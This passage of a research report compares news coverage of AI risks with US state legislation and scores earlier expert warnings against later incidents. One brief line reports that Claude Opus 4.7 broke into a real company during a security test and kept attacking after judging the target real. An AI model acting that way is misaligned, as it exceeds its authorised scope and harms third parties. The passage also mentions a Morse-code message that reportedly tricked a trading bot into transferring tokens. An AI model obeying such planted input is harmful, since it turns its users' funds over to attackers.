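| Diseases and accidents | Diseases killed about 16 times as many people | More than three times as many were about accidents |
| Diseases and homicides | Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people | About three times as many were about homicides |

An accidental death got roughly 50 times as many articles as a death from disease (16 × 3), and a homicide got roughly 300 times as many. Homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long.

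The newspapers' choices matched what people believed. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how often different causes of death occur. Participants thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, and that homicides killed about as many as strokes, which actually killed 11 times as many. The correlation between these estimates and the number of deaths reported in the newspapers was about 0.70. When the researchers held the true death rates constant, it rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other, so people tended to overestimate the same causes of death that the newspapers overreported. Slovic and colleagues warn that this does not prove the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors may also print what readers already care about.

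The pattern has persisted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) examines 15 causes of death in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the news coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half, though terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year. An analysis of newspapers from 1999 to 2020, which CSSLab at Penn summarises, found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

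Nobody can repeat this study for AI as a whole, because no register records every AI harm. AI harms also lack a common unit. A murder and a heart attack each count as one death, but there is no obvious way to weigh a wrongful arrest against a fake nude.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists possible causes of attention alongside what American legislators did. Two of the seven cases contain a pair of risks with different outcomes, so each of those cases has two rows.

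| Case | Named victims | Sudden event | Known company or agency | New to the public | Organised push for rules | New US laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Some | Yes | Yes | Less each year | City officials | Testing laws and permits |
| Election deepfakes | Candidates | Yes | Rarely | Yes, in 2024 | Politicians themselves | 26 states by the end of 2025 |
| Deepfake fraud | Some | Rarely | Rarely | Less each year | Weak | Few |
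| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No, but newly easy to make | Victims and families | Congress and over 40 states |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bereaved parents | 14 in the first half of 2026 |
| Automated decisions | In arrests, rarely in hiring | Rarely | Yes | Less each year | Civil-rights groups | Broad law repealed, narrow ones passed |
| Job losses | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | An old fear with a new cause | Unions | Almost none |
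| Data centres | Neighbours | No | Yes | Yes | Local residents | 28 in the first half of 2026 |
| Catastrophic risks | None | Only since July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Researchers | Three states |

Such a table can suggest causes but can't establish them. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and nine rows are too few to separate their effects. The factors also tend to occur together, since a named victim usually comes with a datable event and often with a company to sue. The entries are judgements made by people who already know how each case turned out. Finally, every case in the table attracted a good deal of attention at some point. The table omits risks that nobody wrote about, which would be the best test of what attention requires.

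### Victims and sudden events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time as the public. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the event alone was often not enough. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better policy, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

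The theory predicts that attention will jump after an event and lead to policy where somebody is ready to use that attention. The Uber death, the Biden robocall and the Hugging Face break-in all produced the jump. Chatbots fit both parts of the theory, but the focusing event was a lawsuit rather than a death. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and the case became widely known only when his mother sued in October, which gave reporters a document to quote and a person to interview.

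Two cases contradict the theory that risks get attention because of major events. Job losses received more American coverage than any other AI risk without such an event, and warnings of extinction reached governments in 2023, before anything had gone badly wrong.

A named victim might draw attention to a risk even without a sudden event. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. If news works the same way, a risk with a few named victims should get more attention than one that harms many unnamed people.

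Chatbots fit this prediction, and so do sexual deepfakes, which drew far more attention after the Taylor Swift images than after Deeptrace counted thousands of videos. Wrongful arrests are an exception, because several of the known victims have stories as striking as any in the chatbot lawsuits, yet the later cases drew little notice. A sympathetic victim helps a case get attention, but apparently not enough once readers have heard a similar story.

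### Dread, novelty and fading interest

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that people's views of hazards vary along two main dimensions. The first, "dread," combines a feeling of lack of control with the potential for catastrophe and death. The second, "unknown," describes risks that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power, which scored high on both, as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic added that people take an accident in an unfamiliar system as a sign of worse to come, which gives it a "signal" value beyond the harm it does.

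Catastrophic AI risk fits this pattern well because it is both extremely dreadful and unfamiliar. The signal effect also explains why one death in Tempe disrupted the self-driving car industry in 2018, when ordinary traffic killed about 100 Americans a day. Losing a job to AI fits less well. It is unpleasant and partly outside a worker's control, but it is rarely fatal, and unemployment is familiar to most people. It may get coverage because it could affect so many readers.

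Explaining attention by novelty leads to a narrower prediction, that the tenth case of a harm will get less coverage than the first. Our World in Data uses novelty to explain why newspapers neglect heart disease, which kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day and so would make the same headline every day. Coverage of wrongful arrests and driverless cars fits the prediction. Sexual deepfakes are a partial exception, because they had existed for more than six years when attention peaked, although who could make them and how many people saw them had changed by then.

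The economist Anthony Downs introduced the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, and people enthusiastically expect a quick solution. Next, they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines and another problem takes its place, though any agencies and rules created during the period of enthusiasm may survive. Downs thought this cycle most likely when a problem hurts a minority and arises from arrangements that benefit many others.

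Discrimination by automated systems followed this course most closely. It hurts a minority, while the systems save employers and governments money. After the investigations of the late 2010s, Colorado passed an ambitious law. Its officials began to worry about the cost almost at once, and a weaker law survives. But Downs was trying to explain the views of the general public, and the costs worried businesses and a governor more than the public. Driverless cars fit the pattern less well. Their share of AI news has shrunk, but each new crisis has revived interest, so their history looks more like a series of short cycles. Chatbots have been prominent for only two years, which is too short to show whether interest will fade.

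### Sources and repetition

Agenda-setting theory concerns what happens after journalists choose a subject. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, then measured how much emphasis local and national media gave to the same issues. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a correlation of 0.967 between the media's emphasis and the voters' judgments.

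That figure is limited evidence because it compares averages for a handful of broad issues in one town, and the candidates' speeches could have influenced both voters and reporters. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect for AI. In them, headlines about existential risk raised concern about it only slightly. Surveys tend to show larger gaps. In one that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But worried people may also seek out crime news.

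Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how attention to a risk can reinforce itself in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When one person expresses alarm, others hear about the risk more often and find it more plausible. Some people believe it because many others seem to, and some hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Activists, companies or officials can start this kind of cascade deliberately, for good or bad reasons.

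Slovic and colleagues describe an early case that resembles the debate about AI extinction. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned of a remote risk that new organisms would escape from laboratories. People first praised them for their responsibility. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical, and critics turned on the scientists.

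A cascade should make concern grow faster than the evidence. That happened in 2025 with reports of AI-related child abuse material, when the total rose sharply mainly because Amazon had scanned its training data. The theory explains less about sexual deepfakes, because people repeated Deeptrace's 96% figure for years before most legislators acted. It also doesn't help tell a false alarm from a true one. AI-generated abuse videos did increase in 2025, according to analysts who examined the material.

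Singer and Endreny argue in *Reporting on Risk* that sources outside the media usually shape which hazards journalists cover. They found that numerous stories about the space shuttle mentioned no risk before the *Challenger* exploded. In *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that a third of the sources in British coverage of AI came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

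If sources determine coverage, risks that executives and well-known scientists discuss should get more of it. Extinction and job losses fit this prediction, and having such prominent sources may explain why they got so much coverage without a focusing event. Coverage of automated decisions is a counterexample, because ProPublica's reporters analysed the COMPAS scores themselves. Such investigations take months, which may be one reason few outlets have produced them.

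### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues tested whether an outlet's politics affects its coverage of AI. They sorted 7,893 American articles from 69 outlets into five political groups, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table compares the outlets furthest to the left and right. An article can count in more than one domain.

| Risk domain | Left | Right |
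|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

Discrimination took up a larger share of coverage in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones, but the study's examples show that the outlets meant different things by it. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and about the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Right-leaning outlets wrote that ChatGPT favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. The outlets also differed on "misuse", which included fears that the government would make AI "woke" in the right-leaning coverage and fears that AI would spread far-right propaganda in the left-leaning coverage.

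Heavy coverage from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets didn't amount to shared support for a law, because the outlets focused on different problems. A reader angry about Gemini's pictures had little reason to support Colorado's rules on hiring software. On AI safety, too, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might escape control or cause extinction, while left-leaning ones concentrated on weak safeguards in products such as ChatGPT.

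Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but only about 460 of the articles came from the outlets furthest to the right. Articles from the same outlet also tend to resemble each other, so a few prolific publishers could have shaped the result. The study period included the February 2024 controversy over Gemini's pictures, so a sample from another year might show a smaller gap.

An outlet's politics may also affect how it treats a subject more than whether it covers it. Our World in Data found that the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News divided their coverage among causes of death in similar ways. For AI, the outlets near the centre, which published most of the articles, covered socioeconomic harms about as often as those on the left.

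Political leaning poorly explains which cases led to laws. American news covered human-computer interaction less than any other domain, but both parties later made chatbots a priority.

### What happens after an incident

An incident can also lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or a change to the product without any new law. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They used a language model to list any responses reported in one news article per entry, and it found and classified responses in 6,893 entries.

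| Reported response | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 34–45% |
| An investigation | 30–43% |
| Limits on the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

Legal or regulatory action appears in only about 24% to 32% of all entries, including those without a classified response. The share for AI harms in general may be lower, because a journalist can hear of a case through a lawsuit, while companies fix many faults without telling anyone. It could also be higher, because the AIID entries rely on the earliest article, which would miss a lawsuit filed months later. The figures don't measure whether a response worked.

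Popchanovska and colleagues then traced five types of case. Courts acted in all five records about lawyers who filed invented citations, imposing penalties of up to $31,000. The judges had the false documents in front of them and already had the power to punish the people responsible. The records about error-filled AI articles at the technology site CNET include corrections and a pause but no legal action. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they illustrate the range of responses but don't measure it.

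Richards and colleagues asked whether a response is more likely when the culprit is known. The AIID's editors marked 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as containing a response. Only five were official statements that a company made on its own initiative. The rest quoted spokespeople or described what victims, politicians and others did.

The same known organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with responses. With so few incidents, that gap could easily be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were 9% of the database but 29% of those with responses. That is about 14 incidents where four or five would be expected, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. But 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the editors began marking responses in 2023, just as deepfakes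 were becoming common, so the result may partly reflect when the editors started.

Richards and colleagues suggest that people demand new laws because they have no one to hold responsible. Their main example is the high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nudes of students circulated in 2023. Parents organised because they thought the school had done too little. Police had not recovered any of the images. A 14-year-old who said she was one of more than 30 victims founded a charity and went to Washington with her mother to meet lawmakers. A Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in Congress. The Justice Department said existing law covered such images of children, but it could not cite any prosecutions.

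A known company also seems to matter, because victims can sue it, as happened with OpenAI, and regulators can order its vehicles off the road, as happened with Cruise. Who the victim is may matter too. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when its software later harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found only one response to harms from government systems, Detroit's changes to its rules on facial recognition searches, and none where a business had deployed another company's language model. These comparisons involve so few cases that they show only that an obvious culprit doesn't guarantee a response.

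### When attention leads to a law

Attention gets a risk onto the legislative agenda, but legislators also need a bill that can pass. A bill is more likely to pass when the harm is easy to define, existing law has a gap, few companies bear the cost, and both parties can support it. Comparing three pairs of risks tests these conditions better than comparing the full list of cases, because the risks in each pair have much in common.

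- Election deepfakes and deepfake fraud use the same tools. Fraud was already a crime, and lying about a candidate often was not. Legislators wrote many more laws for elections.
- Job losses and data centres share a risk domain, but a restriction on automation would affect employers everywhere, while a data centre has an owner and an address. States have passed dozens of laws on data centres and almost none on displacement.
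- A general ban on algorithmic discrimination and a limit on health insurers' use of AI both address unfair automated decisions. Colorado's general law affected most large employers, lenders and landlords, and collapsed, while both Republican and Democratic states passed laws on insurers.

Laws on frontier models show the importance of party support. Only three states, all with Democratic governors, have passed them, even though most of the cost falls on a few very large developers, the laws use numerical thresholds, and no older law required safety plans. The party division is not complete, since Republican legislators in Illinois voted for that state's bill, but the Trump administration's opposition probably discouraged Republican states.

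In 2019, the harm from sexual deepfakes was already easy to define, there was a gap in the law, and few companies would have defended the practice. These conditions were not enough by themselves, and most states did not pass laws until the victims included ordinary schoolchildren. Public attention and a workable bill both seem necessary, which is why the amount of news coverage alone predicts legislation poorly.

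Republicans and Democrats usually don't write AI laws together, even when both support them. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws passed in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of those passed by July 2026. The share with main sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7%. But Republican and Democratic states separately passed similar laws on a growing number of subjects, including chatbots, mental health, professional licensing and sexual deepfakes.

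### The December 2025 order

One possible reason for this convergence is the executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But it listed subjects that federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres.

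State legislators then passed many more laws on companion chatbots and stricter ones on data centres. Brennen thinks the order may have encouraged this by signalling which laws were less likely to provoke a federal challenge. But the signal was weaker than it sounds, because the exemptions apply to a federal law that the order asks officials to propose to Congress, and the instructions to the task force list no exemptions.

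The timing is also weak evidence, because both trends had begun before the order. California and New York had already passed chatbot laws, parents had testified in the Senate, and Brennen's centre had predicted that chatbots would be the busiest subject of 2026. Some states had started to restrict data centres in 2025, and the number of data centre laws hardly changed the following year. Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn plenty of attention without the order.

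If the threats had worked as intended, Republican states and those with the most broadband money at stake should have been less likely to pass AI laws. By July 2026, 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, a small difference. The comparison by broadband money depends on how California is counted. In July, when California had not yet passed an AI law that year, states that had passed one stood to receive $742 million on average, compared with $921 million for those that had not. California has since passed one, and moving it to the other group reverses the pattern, with averages of $874 million for states that passed a law and $780 million for the rest.

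Fewer states had passed an AI law by July 2026 than a year earlier. The order may have deterred some states, but four, including Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session. Consumer protection laws also increased, although the order did not exempt them.

The order applied to every state at once, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison, but they could look for its effects in the history of individual bills. If legislators had drafted chatbot and data centre bills before December 2025 and passed them with few changes, the order probably mattered little. It mattered more if they dropped bills on other subjects soon after the order and cited the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding.

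## Whether earlier warnings matched later harm

Two groups of experts, one publishing in 2018 and the other in 2020, correctly warned of voice and video impersonation, phishing and AI-assisted hacking. They largely overlooked sexual deepfakes, and neither group considered emotional reliance on chatbots. News coverage from 2022 to 2024 poorly predicted which kinds of incident the AI Incident Database (AIID) later added. These tests use only warnings made before the harm, because people can fit later warnings to what has already happened.

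### How to score a warning

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hit | The harm happened within the stated period, and there is good evidence of it |
| False alarm | The period ended without the harm, and people would have noticed it |
| Miss | A serious harm within the document's subject happened, but the experts left it out or ranked it low |
| Cannot yet be judged | The period has not ended, or no available record would show the harm |

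Ranking future crimes is a harder test of foresight than listing them, because a list of every conceivable crime would never miss one. A lack of recorded cases counts against a warning only if the harm is hard to hide. For example, a terrorist attack with a driverless car would be world news within hours, but many blackmail victims tell nobody.

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Suppose experts warn of a scam that would rob 10,000 people if nobody intervened, and banks respond with checks that stop 9,000 of the thefts. Only 1,000 people are robbed, so the warning looks exaggerated. Researchers could detect this by counting attempted thefts as well as losses, or by comparing places that acted on the warning with places that did not.

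A warning can seem to come true simply because it prompts journalists to look for cases and report more of them.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described 19 kinds of attack that were already possible or plausible within five years. The project began with a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. Its warnings were about what was likely if defenders failed to prepare, and the paper did not rank the attacks or present them as firm forecasts. If an attack never came, it is therefore hard to prove that the warning was a false alarm, because good defences could have prevented the attack.

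| Warning | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing, and impersonation by voice or video | Common in the AIID, mostly from 2023 onwards | Hit, but mostly late |
| Automated hacking | An AI-run campaign against about 30 targets in 2025 | Hit, but late |
| Attacks on weaknesses in AI systems | A Morse code message reportedly got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens in May 2026 | Hit, but late |
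| Terrorist attacks with driverless cars or service robots | None known by early 2023 | Probable false alarm |
| Fake videos of political leaders | Many cases, but little evidence that they changed major elections | Hit, with uncertain effects |
| Disinformation tailored to each voter | Some AI manipulation, but not yet widespread, according to Bengio and colleagues | Cannot yet be judged |

Brundage and colleagues identified the right kinds of attack but expected some of them too soon. Their five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, just as recorded deepfakes began to surge. The hacking campaign came more than two years later. In that campaign, AI reportedly found vulnerabilities, stole credentials and extracted data, according to the AI Incident Database.

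Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast has a number and a date, but it can't be checked because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, skilled staff or simple automation.

The report's broadest claim has held up well. The report claimed that discussions of AI's social effects had focused on unintended harms, such as algorithmic bias, and neglected deliberate ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of recorded incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

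Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of a harm that earlier warnings missed. They began to spread in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing, and the researchers gave them one paragraph. The researchers treated the videos as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see, and did not discuss the harm to the women in them. They also thought that a crackdown by Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the spread. The crackdown may have helped, but Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos was still growing quickly in 2019.

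They foresaw that chatbots could win people's trust through long conversations, but considered only criminal uses of this ability. They explicitly excluded mass unemployment, and their subject did not cover emotional reliance on an ordinary product or attacks that no person intended, so these omissions are not failed predictions. In July 2026, the AIID listed an attack of this last kind, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company during a security test and kept attacking after recognising that the target was probably real.

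### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

Researchers at University College London (UCL) ranked AI crime threats. The university's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), describes 20 crimes that AI could assist over the next 15 years. The study's abstract gives the number as 18, but its text describes 20, with six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low.

The ranking came from a two-day workshop in February 2019 with 31 people from universities, companies, police and government. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. The researchers averaged the groups' ratings and combined them:

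threat = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

A crime therefore had to be both feasible and damaging to rank high. One that scored 2 for achievability and 2 for difficulty of defeat, but −1 for harm and −1 for profit, would get −2 overall.

| Concern | Crime | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation | Voice-cloning and deepfake scams in many countries | Hit |
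| High | Tailored phishing | AI very likely contributed to its growth | Hit |
| High | AI-written fake news | Many cases, with uncertain effects | Hit |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | No category for such attacks in Atherton's summer list | Cannot yet be judged |
| High | Disruption of AI-controlled systems | Small attacks on chatbots and trading bots | Cannot yet be judged |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | Individual cases, total unknown | Cannot yet be judged |
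| Medium | AI-assisted cyberattacks | The campaign against about 30 targets | Hit |
| Medium | Selling fake AI products | An AI-themed investment scam reportedly used 15,500 web domains | Hit |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | A conviction involving at least six women | Miss |

The ranking's most accurate warning was about impersonation, which it placed first. Participants imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents. Later scams with cloned voices closely resemble this. It is too early to call any of the six high-concern crimes a false alarm, because the 15-year period the ranking covers runs into the mid-2030s.

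The participants rated stalking low because each offence targets one person, and they saw little scope for committing it on a large scale. The 20 crimes did not include sexual deepfakes. The reasoning about scale has since proved weak, because cheap tools can make offences against individuals widespread. A fake nude usually harms one person, but about 6% of the young Americans in Thorn's survey said someone had made a fake nude of them.

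Some low-ranked crimes, such as manipulating recommendation algorithms, were already widespread in 2019, so checking whether a crime has happened at all is a weak test of the ranking. It would be better to compare how much harm each crime has done. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

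### News coverage and later incidents

Allaham and colleagues' six-country news sample ends in October 2024. The older classification of 988 AIID incidents probably dates from spring 2025, so the 510 further incidents in the June 2026 total were all added after the news sample ended.

| Risk domain | News rank, 2022–2024 | Incidents added later | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 1 | Very few | 7 |
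| Malicious actors and misuse | 2 | 284 | 1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 4 | 53 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 87 | 2 |
| Privacy and security | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction | 7 | Most of the remaining 26 or so | 6 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 56, so Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 56) / (7 × 48) = 0

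The order of risks in the news had no overall correlation with their order among later additions, but a correlation of 0.21 with their order among all recorded incidents. Without socioeconomic harms, the correlation is 0.60 for later additions and 0.94 for all incidents. Discrimination accounts for most of the difference between 0.60 and 0.94, because it was prominent in the news but made up only 5% of the additions.

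Simply assuming that new incidents would follow the same order as the 988 already in the database would have given a better forecast, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the database's entry rules excluded gradual harms in both periods, so this higher correlation does not make it a better guide to harm.

The subtraction assumes that older incidents kept their labels, which is doubtful for misinformation. Misinformation ranks second among the additions, yet Booth reported that misinformation incidents fell in 2025. Labels also vary between research teams. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) classified the 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025 and put 27% of them, or about 235, under discrimination and toxicity. The larger set of 988 incidents has only 219 in that category. The count couldn't have fallen as the database grew unless the two teams' models applied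 the categories differently.

The rise in malicious use does not depend on the subtraction. Malicious use made up 57% of incidents from 2025 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's snapshot. It had ranked second in news coverage overall and first in four of the six countries, so this part of the coverage matched later incidents. There is no equivalent figure for 2026, but scams, political influence operations and sexual imagery account for 64 (43%) of the 148 additions in Atherton's list from summer 2026, or about 37% without the Kosovo entries. Atherton's groups do not match MIT's domains, so these lower shares are not evidence of a decline.

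Warnings about entry-level work may prove correct in the United States, where the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs kept growing after the sampled articles appeared. The Canadian data point the other way. Heavy coverage of socioeconomic harms looks like a false alarm when judged by the AIID, but the AIID relies on news reports and the employment data do not. Any forecast of mass unemployment by mid-2026 was a false alarm.

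The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos independently confirms that some malicious use grew, though fraud statistics can't provide the same check. News coverage seems to have missed harm from human-computer interaction, the risk category it covered least. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots already gave millions of poor responses to Americans in distress in 2024, when journalists were paying the subject little attention.

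### Did experts do better than the news?

Rao and colleagues compared AIID incidents with 967 risks that researchers had described in 43 published frameworks. They also examined the risks that developers listed in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. The table adds the six-country news sample, rescaled so that its seven domains total 100%.

| Risk domain | Researchers | Developers | News | Incidents to January 2025 |
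|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 17% | 4% | 22% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 3% | 10% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 0.6% | 6% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 18% | Under 2% | 24% | 4% |

On malicious use and misinformation, news coverage matches the recorded incidents better than the researchers' lists do. The comparison favours news coverage because the database draws on the news. It also disadvantages the researchers' lists, because a framework may mention a risk without treating it as likely. Rao and colleagues think experts underestimate fraud and manipulation because these depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. They defend the attention to socioeconomic harms as forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear.

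The developers' column is weak evidence of what developers expect. About 85% of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section had no real information in that section, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

Specialists in crime and security anticipated fraud, describing impersonation scams in 2018 and 2019. The news sample starts in 2022, so it can't show whether journalists were as early. The experts at both workshops did poorly at anticipating harm from sexual images, as did the press, which concentrated on politics. Deeptrace did better because its researchers counted existing videos instead of imagining future attacks. Emotional reliance on chatbots got little attention from anyone. Human-computer interaction, the domain that includes it, made up 7% of the researchers' risks and 6% of the rescaled news coverage, so the researchers had no real advantage over the press.

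### A forecast to check in 2030

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), will allow a stricter test because its experts gave probabilities and a deadline. It asked the 272 experts who rated economic sectors in late 2025 how severe each of the 24 risks would be over the following five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

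The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective steps. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
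| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order of these five means little, but the probabilities can be tested. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. The number of risks that should lead to catastrophe by late 2030 is therefore at least:

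(18 × 0.10) + (6 × 0.05) = 2.1

If no catastrophe happened, the experts would look too pessimistic, but how much depends on whether the risks are linked. If the risks were independent, the experts' estimates would imply at most an 11% chance of no catastrophe (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶). If one catastrophe would set off all the others, that chance could be almost 80%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a joint probability, and they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

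Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but could choose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how prominent the risk was, or harms that their severity scale does not capture. If overreliance turns out to be among the most damaging risks by 2030, the experts' choices of top concerns will have predicted its harm better than their severity ratings.

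Someone will also have to decide which of the study's scenarios occurred. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The severity scale, as the study summarises it, also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin above $100 billion.

Catastrophes are too rare to test most of the ratings, so the lower levels of harm will matter more. Scoring them would require data that barely exist today:

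- **Fraud:** repeated surveys of victims, with technical checks on a sample of recordings to establish whether AI made them.
- **Sexual deepfakes:** the same survey questions every year, in several countries.
- **Overreliance:** random samples of conversations from several chatbot companies, with the number of users and follow-up on their health.
- **Jobs:** payroll records that cover new entrants as well as people already in work.
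- **Cyberattacks and loss of control:** reports of failed attempts and near misses as well as damage, with an independent finding on what AI did.

Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can agree on scoring rules now, before anyone knows the results.
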